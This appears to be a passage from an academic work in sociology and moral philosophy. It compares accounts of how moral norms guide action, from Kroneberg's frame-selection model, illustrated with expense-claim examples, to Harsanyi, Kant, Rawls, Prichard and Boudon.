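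A conditional norm may nevertheless depend on people who follow it unconditionally. Lahno argues that if everyone has reason to follow a norm only if others will, nobody yet has a reason to begin. They do have a reason if they know that enough others will follow it regardless. Suppose that in a large population 60% cooperate on principle, 25% have a k of 3 and 15% have a k of 1, and that strangers meet at random. Those with a k of 3 need to be about 59% sure that a partner will cooperate, so they join in. That raises the share of cooperators to 85%, which is enough for those with a k of 1. If only 55% cooperated on principle, neither group would be sure enough of a partner to start. In this example, a difference of five percentage points in the share of unconditional cooperators, which experiments can measure, determines whether everyone else cooperates.

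## Moral norms as the background that defines a situation

An employee may treat honesty as an end, a means or a constraint, but in each case she has noticed that she could pad her expense claim. Some sociologists think much moral conduct begins earlier, when a person defines the situation she is in.

### The logic of appropriateness

The organisation theorist James March and the political scientist Johan Olsen held that people often act by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? They called this the logic of appropriateness and contrasted it with a logic of consequences, in which people ask what each option would bring about. In *The logic of appropriateness*, they write that people follow rules they see as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate, and try to fulfil the obligations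 of a role, an identity or a membership.

A judge who finds her cousin's name on a case file recognises a conflict of interest and steps aside, because that is what judges do when they have one. If he is a distant cousin whom she met once at a wedding, she may have to think hard, but she thinks about which rule fits the case, not about what she would gain.

Goldmann (2005), in *Appropriateness and consequences*, objects that the two logics overlap considerably, and that it is hard to tell whether March and Olsen mean them as theories, perspectives or ideal types. For example, if a fund manager asks what a person in her position should do, the answer is to look for the best return, so following the logic of appropriateness requires her to calculate consequences. The logics' status matters because evidence can count against a theory, but hardly against a perspective.

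Opp replies to March and Olsen that incentives can explain how people match rules to situations. Suppose an employee had a 30-euro dinner with an old friend who is also a client. Her firm pays for business dinners but not private ones. She knows the rule, but the dinner fits both descriptions, and she has a 30-euro incentive to call it a business dinner.

Opp's reply is convincing for cases like the dinner, but less so for a train ticket to a client's office, which she could hardly describe in two ways. Incentives might explain why her firm has the rule and why she once learned it, but that is not evidence that she considered them when she entered the ticket. March and Olsen leave open when people match rules to situations and when they calculate, and a theory that included both would need to specify this.

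### Frames, scripts and two modes

The German sociologist Hartmut Esser set out to build such a theory, and Clemens Kroneberg gave it its present form. Kroneberg (2009), in *Das Modell der Frame-Selektion*, divides action into three selections. The agent first selects a frame, which is her definition of the situation. She then selects a script, a programme of conduct for such situations, which may contain moral norms, routines or emotional reactions. Finally, she selects an action. Most rational-choice theories deal only with this last step. Parsons held that every act has a normative orientation, but his later critics pointed out that a norm can guide someone only after she has worked out what situation she is in. Kroneberg incorporates their point by placing the selection of a frame first.

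Kroneberg (2006), in *The definition of the situation and variable rationality*, distinguishes two modes in which each selection can happen: automatic-spontaneous and reflecting-calculating. In the automatic mode, the agent selects the frame, script or action most strongly activated in her mind. In the calculating mode, she compares alternatives. Esser (2010), in *Die (Un-)Bedingtheit von Regeln und Normen*, gives the example of a snake in the woods. A layman jumps in fright and a snake expert follows a practised routine, both without deliberating. With enough time and information, either could stop and weigh the options.

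Few actions are automatic in every respect. Kroneberg adapts an example from Etzioni about people looking for a flat. Some search only in their own district and never ask whether they should, but they compare the flats there with great care. They follow the script "look in this district" automatically and calculate about everything it leaves open. A sociologist may class their search as automatic or calculating, depending on which difference in behaviour she wants to explain. A person acting in the automatic mode may also have thought about her norm before. An option may seem to her the only one possible because of a long moral argument she had years earlier.

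Kroneberg uses the same idea to reconstruct Weber's value rationality. An absolute value requires the agent to disregard everything else she wants, and she does so automatically. But the value rarely determines exactly what she should do, so, like the man avenging his sister, she has to deliberate about how to carry it out. This also suggests where some constraints come from. Heath's agent deletes forbidden options before comparing the rest, and in Kroneberg's model a person does this for as long as the script remains active. If she comes to doubt that the script applies, she may consider the forbidden options again.

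### How a norm becomes active

Kroneberg gives each frame, script and action an activation weight, AW, between 0 and 1. For a frame *i*, the weight is the match *m*ᵢ, meaning how well the frame fits the situation as the agent immediately experiences it:

AW(Fᵢ) = *m*ᵢ = *o*ᵢ × *l*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ

- *o*ᵢ is the degree to which objects that are significant for the frame are present. Objects here include other people's gestures and remarks.
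- *l*ᵢ is the strength of the mental link between those objects and the frame.
- *a*ᵢ is the frame's general availability, or how firmly it is rooted in the agent's mind.

Twenty seconds of silence in a conversation, for instance, is an object that some people link strongly to the frame "this is going badly". Kroneberg expects such links to differ between cultures and social circles.

The weight of a script *j* depends on the match of the frame that the agent has already selected:

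AW(Sⱼ|Fᵢ) = *m*ᵢ × *a*ⱼ|ᵢ × *a*ⱼ

The accessibility *a*ⱼ|ᵢ measures how strongly the frame and surroundings bring the script to mind. The availability *a*ⱼ measures how firmly the script is rooted in the agent. If the script is a norm, *a*ⱼ is the degree to which she has internalised it, which takes more than knowing it.

For an action *k*, a last factor comes in:

AW(Aₖ|Fᵢ,Sⱼ) = AW(Sⱼ|Fᵢ) × *a*ₖ|ⱼ

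Here *a*ₖ|ⱼ is the degree to which the script settles the choice. "Be honest" settles whether to claim expenses for a taxi ride that never happened, but it may not settle whether a dinner with a client counts as a business expense.

Because the factors multiply, a single low value weakens a norm's influence on a particular occasion. A man may have internalised a strict code of honour, but if nothing about an expense form activates it, *a*ⱼ|ᵢ is zero and the code has no effect. The weights also never rise from one step to the next, so people question what they should do more often than what kind of situation they are in.

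### When a person starts to calculate

A strongly activated alternative does not always prevail. Psychologists who study the two kinds of thinking have found that people deliberate more when much is at stake, when they have the opportunity, when it takes little effort and when no response comes strongly to mind. Kroneberg combines these four influences by treating the choice of mode as if it were a decision under uncertainty. For the choice of a frame, he uses the following quantities:

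- *p* is the probability, as the agent perceives it, that she has enough opportunity to reflect successfully.
- C is the cost of reflection in time and energy.
- Uᵢ is the benefit of using frame *i* when it is the right one.
- U_rc is the benefit of discovering, by reflection, that a different frame is right.
- C_f is the cost of using a wrong frame.

The match *m*ᵢ serves as the probability that the frame which first comes to mind is right. If the agent stays in the automatic mode, she can expect

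*m*ᵢUᵢ − (1 − *m*ᵢ)C_f.

If she reflects, she always pays C. When her first frame was right, reflection confirms it. When it was wrong, she discovers this with probability *p* and otherwise makes the same mistake as before. She can therefore expect

*m*ᵢUᵢ + (1 − *m*ᵢ)[*p*U_rc − (1 − *p*)C_f] − C.

The second amount exceeds the first when

*p*(1 − *m*ᵢ)(U_rc + C_f) > C.

So she reflects if the chance that her first frame is wrong and that she would find this out, multiplied by what the discovery is worth, is greater than the cost of thinking. Kroneberg writes U for the sum U_rc + C_f and calls it the motivation to reflect. The same rule governs scripts and actions, with their activation weights in place of the match. Solved for the weight, it says that the agent stays in the automatic mode if

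AW ≥ 1 − C/(*p*U).

The right-hand side is always below 1, because C, *p* and U are positive. A norm with an activation weight of exactly 1 therefore prevails whatever is at stake, which is how Kroneberg represents unconditional obedience. For any weight below 1, high enough stakes will make the agent reflect, provided she has the chance. In a panic, the cost of reflection, C, may exceed *p*U. The right-hand side is then negative, and people act on even weak impulses.

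### The expense claim with a strong and a weak norm

Suppose two employees are each filling in an expense form from their receipts and could add 100 euros they did not spend. Both see the task as recording what they spent. All the usual signs of that frame are present (*o* = 1) and clearly linked to it (*l* = 1), and the frame's availability is 0.95, so the match is 0.95. The frame fully activates the norm "claim only what you spent", and the norm fully determines what to enter. The employees differ only in how far they have internalised the norm.

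Suppose thinking the matter over costs each of them the equivalent of 6 euros, each has a 0.75 chance of doing so successfully, and U is 40 euros. The threshold is then 1 − 6/(0.75 × 40) = 0.80.

| | Strong norm | Weak norm |
|---|---|---|
| Match of the frame | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Internalisation of the norm | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Activation of the honest claim | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.80 |
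| Mode | automatic | calculating |

The employee with the strong norm copies the figures from her receipts, because reflection would be worth only about 3 euros to her, less than it costs. The employee with the weak norm begins to reflect, because reflection is worth about 16 euros to her, but she does not necessarily cheat. Kroneberg lets moral considerations enter the calculation like any others, so strong enough ones can still keep her honest.

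If U doubles to 80 euros, the threshold rises to 0.90 and the first employee still does not calculate, but she begins to once U passes about 82 euros. Until then, the size of the gain does not affect her conduct; after that, the gain, the audits and her conscience all do. An employee with a fixed moral cost, by contrast, always weighs the gain.

The model also explains why announcing more audits might backfire. A memo about padded claims is an object that does not belong to the frame "recording what I spent". If it lowers *o* to 0.8, the match falls to 0.76, below the threshold, and even the first employee starts to wonder what the form is about. She may decide it is a record of her spending after all. Kroneberg then replaces the match with her considered belief, and if that is 0.95 again, she goes back to copying figures. If she decides instead that staff and auditors are playing a game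 against each other, the norm may no longer come to mind.

### When wishes shape the frame

Someone who consciously asks what kind of situation she is in usually wants to get it right. In Kroneberg's example, a police commander watching a demonstration may ask whether provocations are becoming more frequent, whether they signal a readiness for violence, and whether "ready for violence" is a sensible way to think about demonstrations at all. Kroneberg counts this kind of questioning as March and Olsen's logic of appropriateness, carried out in the calculating mode.

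He represents it by multiplying the agent's belief in each frame by her interest in seeing the situation correctly. This interest is the same for every frame, so she picks the one she finds most fitting. But her wishes can add a further term. Suppose the employee is 60% convinced that her dinner was private and 40% that it was business, and that getting it right is worth 100 euros to her. The private frame is then worth 60 euros and the business frame 40. If she adds the 30 euros she could claim, the business frame is worth 70 and she picks it instead.

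This allows for Opp's point about incentives without making every match between rule and situation depend on them. When she enters the train ticket in the automatic mode, only the fit between the rule and the situation matters.

### Another reading of falling cooperation

Esser applies the model to experiments in which players can contribute to a common pool. Cooperation typically declines over the rounds, which Bicchieri attributes to disappointed expectations, but it rises if players can pay to punish one another. A rational-choice theorist can explain the rise by saying that selfish players expect some irrational people to punish them.

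Esser offers a different explanation based on frames. He names two frames after an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, who found that people cooperated more in a game when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game". On his account, some players begin by seeing the common pool as a community and others as Wall Street. The cooperative players take continued defection as evidence that the community frame does not fit, so they drop it and follow their incentives. A punishment restores the community frame for everyone, and those who punish ignore what it costs them.

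Esser also points out that when players can punish each other, cooperation does not collapse in the last round. That is weak evidence against the rational-choice explanation, because players can still punish after the last contributions, so a selfish player still has reason to fear a fine. A better test would replace the punishing players with a computer that deducts the same amounts. Cooperation should rise just as much if players are responding to fear of the fine, but less if punishment works by showing them what kind of group they are in.

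### Goals in the foreground and background

The sociologist Siegwart Lindenberg also holds that people frame situations, but in his goal-framing theory the frame is a goal. He distinguishes three overarching goals: to feel good now, to protect or increase one's resources, and to act appropriately. The goal in the foreground governs what a person notices and remembers and how she evaluates her options. The other two stay in the background and strengthen or weaken the foreground goal.

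An employee whose normative goal is in the foreground thinks about what the rules require. A good name with her employer supports this goal by giving her a material reason to follow the rules. The 100 euros weaken it. As the sum grows, she may first interpret the rules a little more generously and eventually stop thinking about them, because gain is now in the foreground. Lindenberg considers the normative goal the most fragile of the three, so it needs support from institutions and from other people's visible respect for norms. In his theory the money affects her all along, though less than it would if gain were her main concern, whereas in Kroneberg's model it has no effect on an employee in the automatic mode until she crosses a threshold.

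The two theories also disagree about what comes first. Krieg (2020), in *Vom Entwurf zur Handlung*, reports Lindenberg's criticism that Esser neglected "the framing effect of goals", and illustrates it with a foreman who chats with his boss in her office on Monday about the week's orders. On Tuesday he returns to the same office, nervous because he has decided to ask for a raise. Nothing in the room has changed, but he is in a completely different situation, and none of the three factors in Esser's match refers to what he wants.

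Esser answered that Lindenberg makes the opposite mistake, since a person usually acquires her goal by recognising what kind of situation she is in. Krieg thinks both criticisms are correct. Someone short of money may open an expense form already looking for ways to claim more, while someone else may start looking only after noticing that nobody checks the taxi fares. Kroneberg's formula for the match accounts for the unchecked fares but not the shortage of money. A researcher could include current needs by letting them affect how readily a frame comes to mind, but she would then have to measure them too.

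### Options that do not come to mind

The criminologist Per-Olof Wikström gives norms a more specific role. His situational action theory explains crimes as breaches of moral rules, in a process that starts with a temptation or a provocation. A person's own moral rules and those that prevail in her surroundings together form what he calls a moral filter, which determines which ways of responding she perceives. If none of these is criminal, she does not commit a crime. Self-control and deterrence play no part, because she has no criminal impulse for them to restrain.

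Controls become relevant when the two sets of rules conflict. If the employee thinks padding is wrong but her colleagues all encourage it, she needs self-control to stay honest. If she sees nothing wrong with it but works in a strict office, the audits may stop her. More audits should therefore have little effect on people to whom padding does not occur, but this would not show that audits are useless elsewhere.

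The filter in Wikström's theory differs from Kroneberg's automatic mode because it can operate even when someone is calculating. An employee may work out whether claiming the train or the taxi fare is better under her firm's rules without ever thinking of claiming for a journey she didn't make. Kroneberg's model also allows for this, because the frame and the script can limit which actions an agent considers even when she deliberates. But Wikström's theory makes that limit the main explanation.

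It is hard to observe whether moral norms keep people from even considering an option, because asking them whether they thought of padding their claims suggests the idea to them. A better method is to describe the situation, ask people to list everything a person could do in it, and see whether those with strong moral rules leave out the dishonest options.

### Self-interest in reserve

These theorists all place norms in the background, but the philosopher Philip Pettit, in a 1995 article on the "virtual reality" of *homo economicus*, puts self-interest there. He notes that economists explain conduct by self-interest, yet in ordinary life people seem to think about friendship, fairness and what the occasion calls for, and seldom about their own advantage. Pettit suggests that self-interest can matter without entering their thoughts. On his account, people follow habits and norms as long as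 this does not harm their interests too much. If it begins to, they start to consider those interests.

He compares this to a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The posts do not move the ball, and they never touch it if nothing disturbs it. But they would push it back if it went off course, so they explain why its path is stable. Similarly, even though self-interest produces none of the individual acts in a pattern of conduct, it may explain why the pattern lasts.

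Suppose the employee's firm assumes that everyone pads their claims, and so pays only 80% of each one. Her honest claim for 500 euros now brings her 400, and she is 100 euros out of pocket every month. On Pettit's account she notices, and her honesty is in danger, although she had never thought of it as a matter of money. She was not calculating in the earlier months, but she would have started sooner if honesty had begun to cost her money sooner.

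This preserves part of the narrow version of rational-choice theory but makes the claim harder to test. Self-interest in reserve does not affect conduct until honesty would seriously harm a person's interests, so evidence that people are honest when they have little to lose neither supports nor undermines the claim. Pettit's account also conflicts with Kroneberg's at the extreme, because a norm with an activation weight of 1 would hold even when the harm to a person's interests was great enough that Pettit would expect self-interest to intervene. Considerations other than self-interest can also be in reserve. For example, an employee may round up her mileage out of habit until she learns that the money comes out of her colleagues' bonuses, and then stop because she is ashamed.

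### Too many parameters

A theory with enough adjustable quantities can fit almost any behaviour. Kroneberg's model has six that determine activation, and four more (*p*, C, U_rc and C_f) that may differ at each of the three steps, which makes eighteen before the agent weighs any consequences. A sociologist can explain an employee's honesty by saying that her norm was strong, and her cheating by saying that the situation failed to activate it. The model therefore faces the same charge of tautology that Etzioni brought against wide rational-choice theory.

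Kroneberg (2014), in *Frames, Scripts, and Variable Rationality*, holds that a theory of action should be modular, so that researchers can build highly simplified models from it that leave out whatever a question does not require. They can test the model's central prediction without estimating eighteen numbers, because it relates two things they can measure, the strength of a norm and other incentives. The model predicts that the more strongly a person has internalised a norm that clearly applies, the less other incentives affect what she does, and that they have no effect when internalisation is at its maximum. Kroneberg, Yaish and Stocké (2010), in *Norms and Rationality in Electoral Participation and in the Rescue of Jews*, tested this prediction on survey data.

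That reply works well where someone has measured the norm separately from the behaviour, as Opp demanded of his own side, but less well for frames. Kroneberg says that the researcher defines the frames an agent could have selected, usually afterwards. He also concedes that the model contains no testable hypotheses about exactly how a frame alters the agent's calculations until someone adds them for the particular case. So the model is more informative about when people stop responding to incentives than about why they saw the situation as they did.

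### Whether maximising returns

The other objection concerns the choice of mode. The model was supposed to explain how people can follow norms without weighing costs and benefits, yet its threshold comes from weighing the costs and benefits of reflection. The agent may therefore seem to maximise after all, only one step earlier. Critics add that she could not know what reflection is worth before reflecting.

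Kroneberg answers that the choice of mode is a preconscious allocation of attention, which the agent hardly controls. He models it as if it were a decision because decision theory offers a precise way to combine the four influences, and he would give up the formula if experiments showed that they combine differently. As for what the agent knows, he says all the values come from her own characteristics and from features of the situation that she perceives immediately.

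Krieg does not think perception can be that immediate. He discusses Esser's example of an older woman in the country whose husband unexpectedly stays out all night. She keeps the frame "good marriage", partly because she senses how poor her prospects would be without him. But judging those prospects is itself a way of defining a situation, and it is more complicated than the frame it is supposed to explain, so the model would have to explain that judgement too. Krieg concludes that the model is incomplete but not incoherent, because the regress of judgements ends once the agent reaches one that seems to her beyond question. She then has a perfect match and does not need to estimate costs or stakes.

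The charge of maximising is partly right. In the derivation, the activation weight is the probability that the first response is the best one. On that reading, an employee with a weight of 1 never reflects because she has no chance of finding anything better, so her unconditional honesty follows from the maximising formula. But deeply internalising a norm is different from being certain that following it is best. Someone can be deeply attached to honesty and know that it will cost her money.

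Even so, the formula compares the effort of thinking with the risk of a mistake, and never compares honesty with 60 euros. A defender of the wide version of rational-choice theory can accept this and describe the employee as saving herself the effort of thinking, as Opp did with his commuter. But the defender must then also accept that, below the threshold, changes in how much the employee could gain by cheating do not affect what she does.

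## How moral theories place norms, and where sociology differs

An employee who copies the figures from her receipts without thinking of padding them is following a norm. A sociologist can describe the employee's frame without deciding whether the norm is good, but a moral philosopher cannot avoid that question. Philosophers also assign norms different roles in action, but they are describing how a person ought to decide, so a moral theory could be right about honesty even if hardly anyone were honest for the reason it gives.

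### Harsanyi: rules as means to the common good

Consequentialists hold that people should choose actions for the states of affairs those actions bring about. Utilitarians add that the value of a state of affairs depends only on people's welfare, which can be added up across people. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, object that persons then matter no more as individuals than petrol tanks do in an analysis of national fuel consumption. For utilitarians, welfare is the end, and people should follow moral norms because doing so promotes it.

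In an essay that Sen and Williams reprint, the economist John Harsanyi treats ethics as a branch of the theory of rational behaviour, alongside decision theory and game theory. He holds that each person has two sets of preferences. Her personal preferences guide her everyday behaviour and favour herself, her family and her friends. Her moral preferences are those she has when she forces herself to be impartial, which she may do very rarely.

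To find out what she morally prefers, she imagines choosing between two societies with an equal chance of occupying any position in either. A rational person would choose the society that offers her the higher expected utility. With *n* positions, that is

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/*n*,

the average utility of everyone in the society. Suppose one pay scheme gives three colleagues utilities of 9, 6 and 3, and another gives each of them 5. The averages are 6 and 5, so each colleague should morally prefer the first scheme, including the one who gets only 3 from it.

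Harsanyi also reaches this result without the imaginary gamble. He assumes that everyone's personal preferences and the moral judge's preferences are consistent, and that the judge prefers any change that somebody wants and nobody opposes. Her moral ranking is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, with equal weights if she treats everyone alike. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, which is that these utility numbers, which economists infer from the risks people take, may not measure well-being. Harsanyi answers that such risks reveal how much people want things, since a man who buys a lottery ticket at terrible odds may badly need a deposit for a car. But the man may also buy the ticket just because he enjoys gambling.

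The criterion would make honesty depend on the case if it were applied to single acts. In the office where ten colleagues share a bonus pool, the employee gains 90 euros from a false claim of 100, and the others lose 90 between them. If she is so short of money that a euro does her twice as much good as it does them, the false claim raises total welfare, apart from any small loss of trust.

Harsanyi avoids this conclusion by applying the criterion to rules. He asks what would happen if everyone knew that the rule allowed padding in such cases. Colleagues could no longer rely on one another's claims, and the firm would have to check every receipt. He makes the same argument about promises. A single broken promise does little damage to trust, but people would hesitate to do anything in return for a promise if they knew that the rule allowed many exceptions.

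Rules also help people coordinate. In Harsanyi's example, 1,000 people favour a measure that 800 others will vote against, and voting is a slight nuisance. A supporter who considers only the effect of her own vote will vote only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to do so, which is very unlikely. Most supporters therefore stay home, and the measure fails. If all 1,000 instead follow whichever common rule has the best results, they all vote and the measure passes.

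Harsanyi justifies moral rules as means, but he treats them almost as constraints on individual decisions, because he allows people to break them for immediate social benefit only in rare cases. Sen and Williams point out that this raises a question about society, namely who holds the utilitarian justification if ordinary people follow the rules without thinking of it.

Harsanyi also limits how much morality may demand. A strict utilitarian who wants to read a novel would have to ask whether she could do more good by helping the poor. He therefore adds a value V for being free to choose. If the best action has a social utility of 100 and V is 5, an action worth 97 is also permissible, but one worth 90 is not. Within that margin people may do as they like, so the general good works partly as a limit on their personal ends. He admits that his theory does not cover one duty, the duty to accept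 the truth even if doing so has no social benefit.

### Kant and Herman: duty as a limit on every other end

Immanuel Kant held that duty limits how a person may pursue all her ends, including her own happiness, and that duty does not derive from any further end. His best-known illustration is a shopkeeper who treats inexperienced customers honestly solely because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires by never overcharging them, but Kant denies that honesty from this motive has moral worth.

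The philosopher Barbara Herman (1981) extends the point to kinder motives in *On the Value of Acting From the Motive of Duty*. She imagines someone who sees a person struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum, helps out of sympathy, and so assists a thief. The helper's sympathy gave her a reason to lift the load without giving her a reason to ask whether she should.

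*Moral Deliberation and Desire Development* (2009) explains Herman's view that duty can limit other motives, such as sympathy, without replacing them. This constraint usually stays in the background. A woman may help her friend simply because she is fond of him, as long as her commitment to duty would have stopped her if helping had been wrong.

Herman later went further, because this only permits people to act from affection. She describes a "deliberative field" in which a person's interests partly shape one another, rather than all pulling in different directions while duty outweighs them. A man who values his marriage, for example, wants a better job that leaves room for it, so he does not seriously consider a post that would keep him away from home. Similarly, an honest employee might want her firm to repay what she spent. An extra 100 euros would not satisfy that desire any better, so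 it does not tempt her.

*Moral Deliberation and Desire Development* questions whether the deliberative field makes much difference by itself. The husband still knows, when he thinks about it, that his interests must give way if they conflict with morality. Herman's more important claim is that desires develop in response to reasons from the start. Hunger begins as mere agitation, and health, manners and perhaps religion shape it into a desire for particular foods. If moral principles shape desires in the same way, self-interest is not a separate force that morality has to restrain. That may describe some people well, but how many is an empirical question.

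Norms can also shape what a person notices. Kant's test of an action applies to the agent's own description of what she is doing and why. If the employee describes her action only as "filling in a form", it will pass the test even if the figures are false. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), Herman therefore argues that people need "rules of moral salience". People learn these rules in their upbringing and use them to pick out features of a situation that call for moral judgement, such as the fact that someone will rely on the figures. The rules do not specify a person's duty, but without them she may not realise that there is anything to decide.

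They resemble the frames of Esser and Kroneberg, but a frame can call up any norm a person has absorbed, including a duellist's code of honour. Herman thinks a person's sense of what matters can be mistaken, because it ought to express respect for persons. *Moral Literacy*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of one of her later books, describes how she compares moral learning to learning to read. Just as a reader must first hear the separate sounds in a word, a moral agent must first grasp the difference between persons and things. In Herman's terms, someone whose upbringing taught her to overlook the suffering of slaves would be morally illiterate, even though her frame would be effective.

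Duty can also guide attention after a choice. Herman, in *Duty and Deontology*, objects to theories that weigh the moral reasons for an action and then give no further guidance until the next decision. Her example is a dentist who has good reason to drill and has the patient's consent. If she has a duty to respect him, she keeps telling him what will hurt and letting him have a say. Towards the end he may just want it to be over, and then the same duty lets her stop talking.

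### Rawls: self-interest within fair terms

John Rawls placed self-interested choice inside conditions that he chose on moral grounds. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people agreeing on principles for their society in an "original position". None of them knows her own wealth, talents or idea of a good life, and none takes an interest in how the others fare. Each tries to secure "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful whatever else she turns out to want.

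Rawls illustrates the method with the example of dividing a cake. If the person who cuts the cake has to take the last slice, she will cut equal slices even if she wants as much cake as possible. Her greed leads her to cut equally only because she has to choose last. Ignorance has a similar effect in the original position, since nobody can favour her own place in society without knowing what it is.

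*Rawls's Instrumentalism* explains why the original position might persuade people whatever their moral convictions. Most people know what it is like to compete for scarce resources, so they might accept principles that rational competitors would choose. Rawls at first called the theory of justice part of the theory of rational choice, but he later withdrew this as an error because the conditions of the choice already express an idea of fairness.

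In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, Rawls (1980) says that the reasonable "presupposes and subordinates" the rational. A rational person pursues her own ends effectively, while a reasonable person is willing to cooperate on terms that others can fairly accept. The reasonable presupposes the rational because people with no ends of their own would gain nothing from cooperating and would not need fair terms. It subordinates the rational because those terms limit which ends people may pursue. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that an interest has no value if satisfying it would require injustice. If padding an expense claim is unjust, the employee should not weigh the 60 euros at all.

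Harsanyi had published his equal-chance model in 1953, and noted that it was almost the same as Rawls's. They disagreed about what people would choose. Rawls did not let the parties assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy, and argued that they would guard against the worst one. By that standard, giving each colleague 5 is better than giving them 9, 6 and 3. Harsanyi considered this rule highly irrational. Taken literally, it also ranks 5 for everyone above 100 for two colleagues and 4.9 for the third. Rawls could reply that he intended the rule for a society's basic institutions, where the worst position may be intolerable, not for every choice under risk.

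Neither Harsanyi nor Rawls can show that a person who cares only about herself must accept his starting point. Bird-Pollan (2009), in *Rawls*, argues that Kant subordinated instrumental reasoning to morality and tried to prove that rational beings owe one another respect. Rawls relies on the subordination without attempting the proof. Harsanyi thinks that no such proof is possible, and that reasoning can establish only what people should do *if* they want to serve everyone's interests impartially. Gauthier had hoped to do without any moral assumption of this kind. Harsanyi and Rawls address their moral arguments to people who already care about impartiality or fairness, and those arguments do not explain how people came to care.

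### Explaining a norm and justifying it

To explain why someone follows a norm, a sociologist needs to know that the person believes in it or expects others to enforce it, but not whether the norm is justified. For example, a code of honour can lead a man to fight a duel even if honour is not worth dying for. A moral theorist wants to know whether the code gives him a good reason to fight.

Explaining why someone follows a norm does not settle whether the norm is justified, or vice versa. An employee may have learned honesty through punishment, but that is no argument against being honest. A sound argument for honesty also does not show that the argument ever influenced her. Harsanyi keeps the two questions separate in his own theory, since he allows that moral preferences may have little effect on everyday behaviour.

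Facts also bear differently on the two kinds of claim. Kalleberg, in *Can Normative Disputes Be Settled Rationally?*, observes that a descriptive claim is false if it does not match reality, whereas acts of discrimination do not refute the norm against discrimination. Such acts do count against a sociologist's claim that the norm governs people's conduct.

A theorist who asks where norms belong in action has to say whether she is explaining norms or justifying them. Coleman and the rule utilitarian both connect norms with people's interests, but Coleman uses those interests to explain why a group demands a norm, while the rule utilitarian uses them to justify having it. The people in an office could demand a norm that makes the world worse, or fail to demand one that would improve it.

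### Prichard: obeying for gain

Some moral theorists go further and deny that a person who obeys a norm for her own advantage is acting morally. The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard argued in "Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?" (1912) that philosophers since Plato had answered the wrong question when they tried to justify doing one's duty by showing that it would make people happy. Such an argument, if it worked, would make a person want to keep her promise without showing her that she ought to. Prichard thought that nobody could prove such an obligation, because people recognise it directly when they consider the situation carefully.

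If Prichard is right, accounts of norms as means explain conduct that merely matches what morality requires. The employee who is honest to protect her reputation is like Kant's shopkeeper. A sociologist still has good reason to study her, since an office may depend on this kind of honesty. A utilitarian can also praise her honesty, because its results are good whatever her motive. People often cannot recognise an obligation as directly as Prichard supposed. Harsanyi objects that many people in slave-holding and caste societies had clear moral intuitions that their society's practices were right.

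Many people obey a norm both because they think they ought to and because doing so benefits them. Ferguson, in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, describes how Kant's interpreters disagree about such cases. Richard Henson holds that an action has moral worth if the motive of duty would have been sufficient on its own. Herman requires duty to be the primary motive. Noa Latham objects that a person who has several motives for an action cannot be moved by only one of them.

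Henson's condition is the easiest to test. Suppose the employee's conscience and her concern for her employer's trust would each be enough to keep her honest, so observing her honesty does not reveal which motive she acted on. If audits stop, conscience is her only remaining reason to be honest, and her continued honesty would show that duty was sufficient. It would not show that duty was her primary motive while the audits lasted, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would.

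### Boudon: people hold norms because they see reasons for them

The French sociologist Raymond Boudon brought explanation closer to justification than most of his colleagues did. He developed Weber's value rationality into what he called axiological rationality. In his view, people hold a norm because they see reasons for it that they think others would also find strong. Kalleberg, who sympathises with the approach, places it between narrow rational-choice theory and theories that trace norms to causes other than reasons, such as socialisation or evolution.

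Boudon's favourite example comes from Adam Smith, who asked why people in eighteenth-century Britain thought that miners should earn more than soldiers. Most of them were neither miners nor soldiers, so they had little to gain from the answer. Boudon reconstructs their reasoning as follows:

- Pay is a reward for a contribution, and equal contributions deserve equal rewards.
- The two jobs take about the same training and carry a similar risk of death.
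- People see a soldier's death as a sacrifice for his country and a miner's as an accident.
- The soldier therefore receives honour and glory, which the miner does not.
- To make the rewards equal, the miner should receive more money.

The belief rests on this argument, which does not depend on what the person who accepts it will gain, so Boudon can call the belief rational without reducing it to self-interest. He wants to explain why people hold the belief, whereas Opp's theory can include it as a motive but mainly explains what people do once they have it.

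An obvious objection is that hardly anyone went through these steps. Boudon replied that people may perceive their reasons only dimly and have trouble putting them into words. That is plausible, because people often sense that a bargain is unfair before they can say why. But it also makes suitable reasons easy to invent afterwards, so Boudon is open to Etzioni's charge of tautology unless researchers test the reasons separately. For example, if Boudon is right about the soldiers, people should think soldiers deserve higher pay in a war that brings them no honour.

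Psychologists have also suggested that reasons may come after moral judgements. Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that these judgements usually spring from quick intuitions, which people then defend as a lawyer defends a client. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues told participants about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception and suffering no harm. Many participants condemned the siblings and continued to do so after running out of reasons. Boudon held that moral feelings themselves rest on reasons, so a quick or strong reaction may still have reasons behind it. Edward Royzman and colleagues gave this view some support in 2015, when they found that many participants did not believe that the siblings would escape harm, and so had a reason for condemning them that the story was meant to exclude.

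Moral disagreement is harder for Boudon to explain. If norms rest on reasons that most people would find strong, it is puzzling that so many people once accepted slavery. Boudon answered that the strength of a reason depends on what people know and on their circumstances. He compared moral beliefs with scientific ones. People who thought that the sun went round the earth had good reasons, given what they could observe, and gave up the belief when better arguments became available. The comparison is less convincing where people profit from a belief. Slave owners had a strong interest in finding the arguments for slavery persuasive, while few people had as much to gain from believing that the sun went round the earth. Boudon partly allowed for this by looking for moral reasons mainly in the judgements of people whose interests are not involved, as in Smith's example.

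Boudon found support in experiments by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked small groups to agree on a principle for distributing income before the members knew what their own incomes would be. Most groups wanted the highest possible average income, provided that nobody fell below a guaranteed minimum, which differs from both Harsanyi's principle and Rawls's. Boudon took the agreement as a sign that the participants saw the same reasons. It does show that people in similar conditions can reach similar judgements without knowing which rule will benefit them. But participants with a similar upbringing might also agree because of what they had learned as children, so agreement alone does not support Boudon's explanation over Parsons's.

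### Whether sociology can stay neutral

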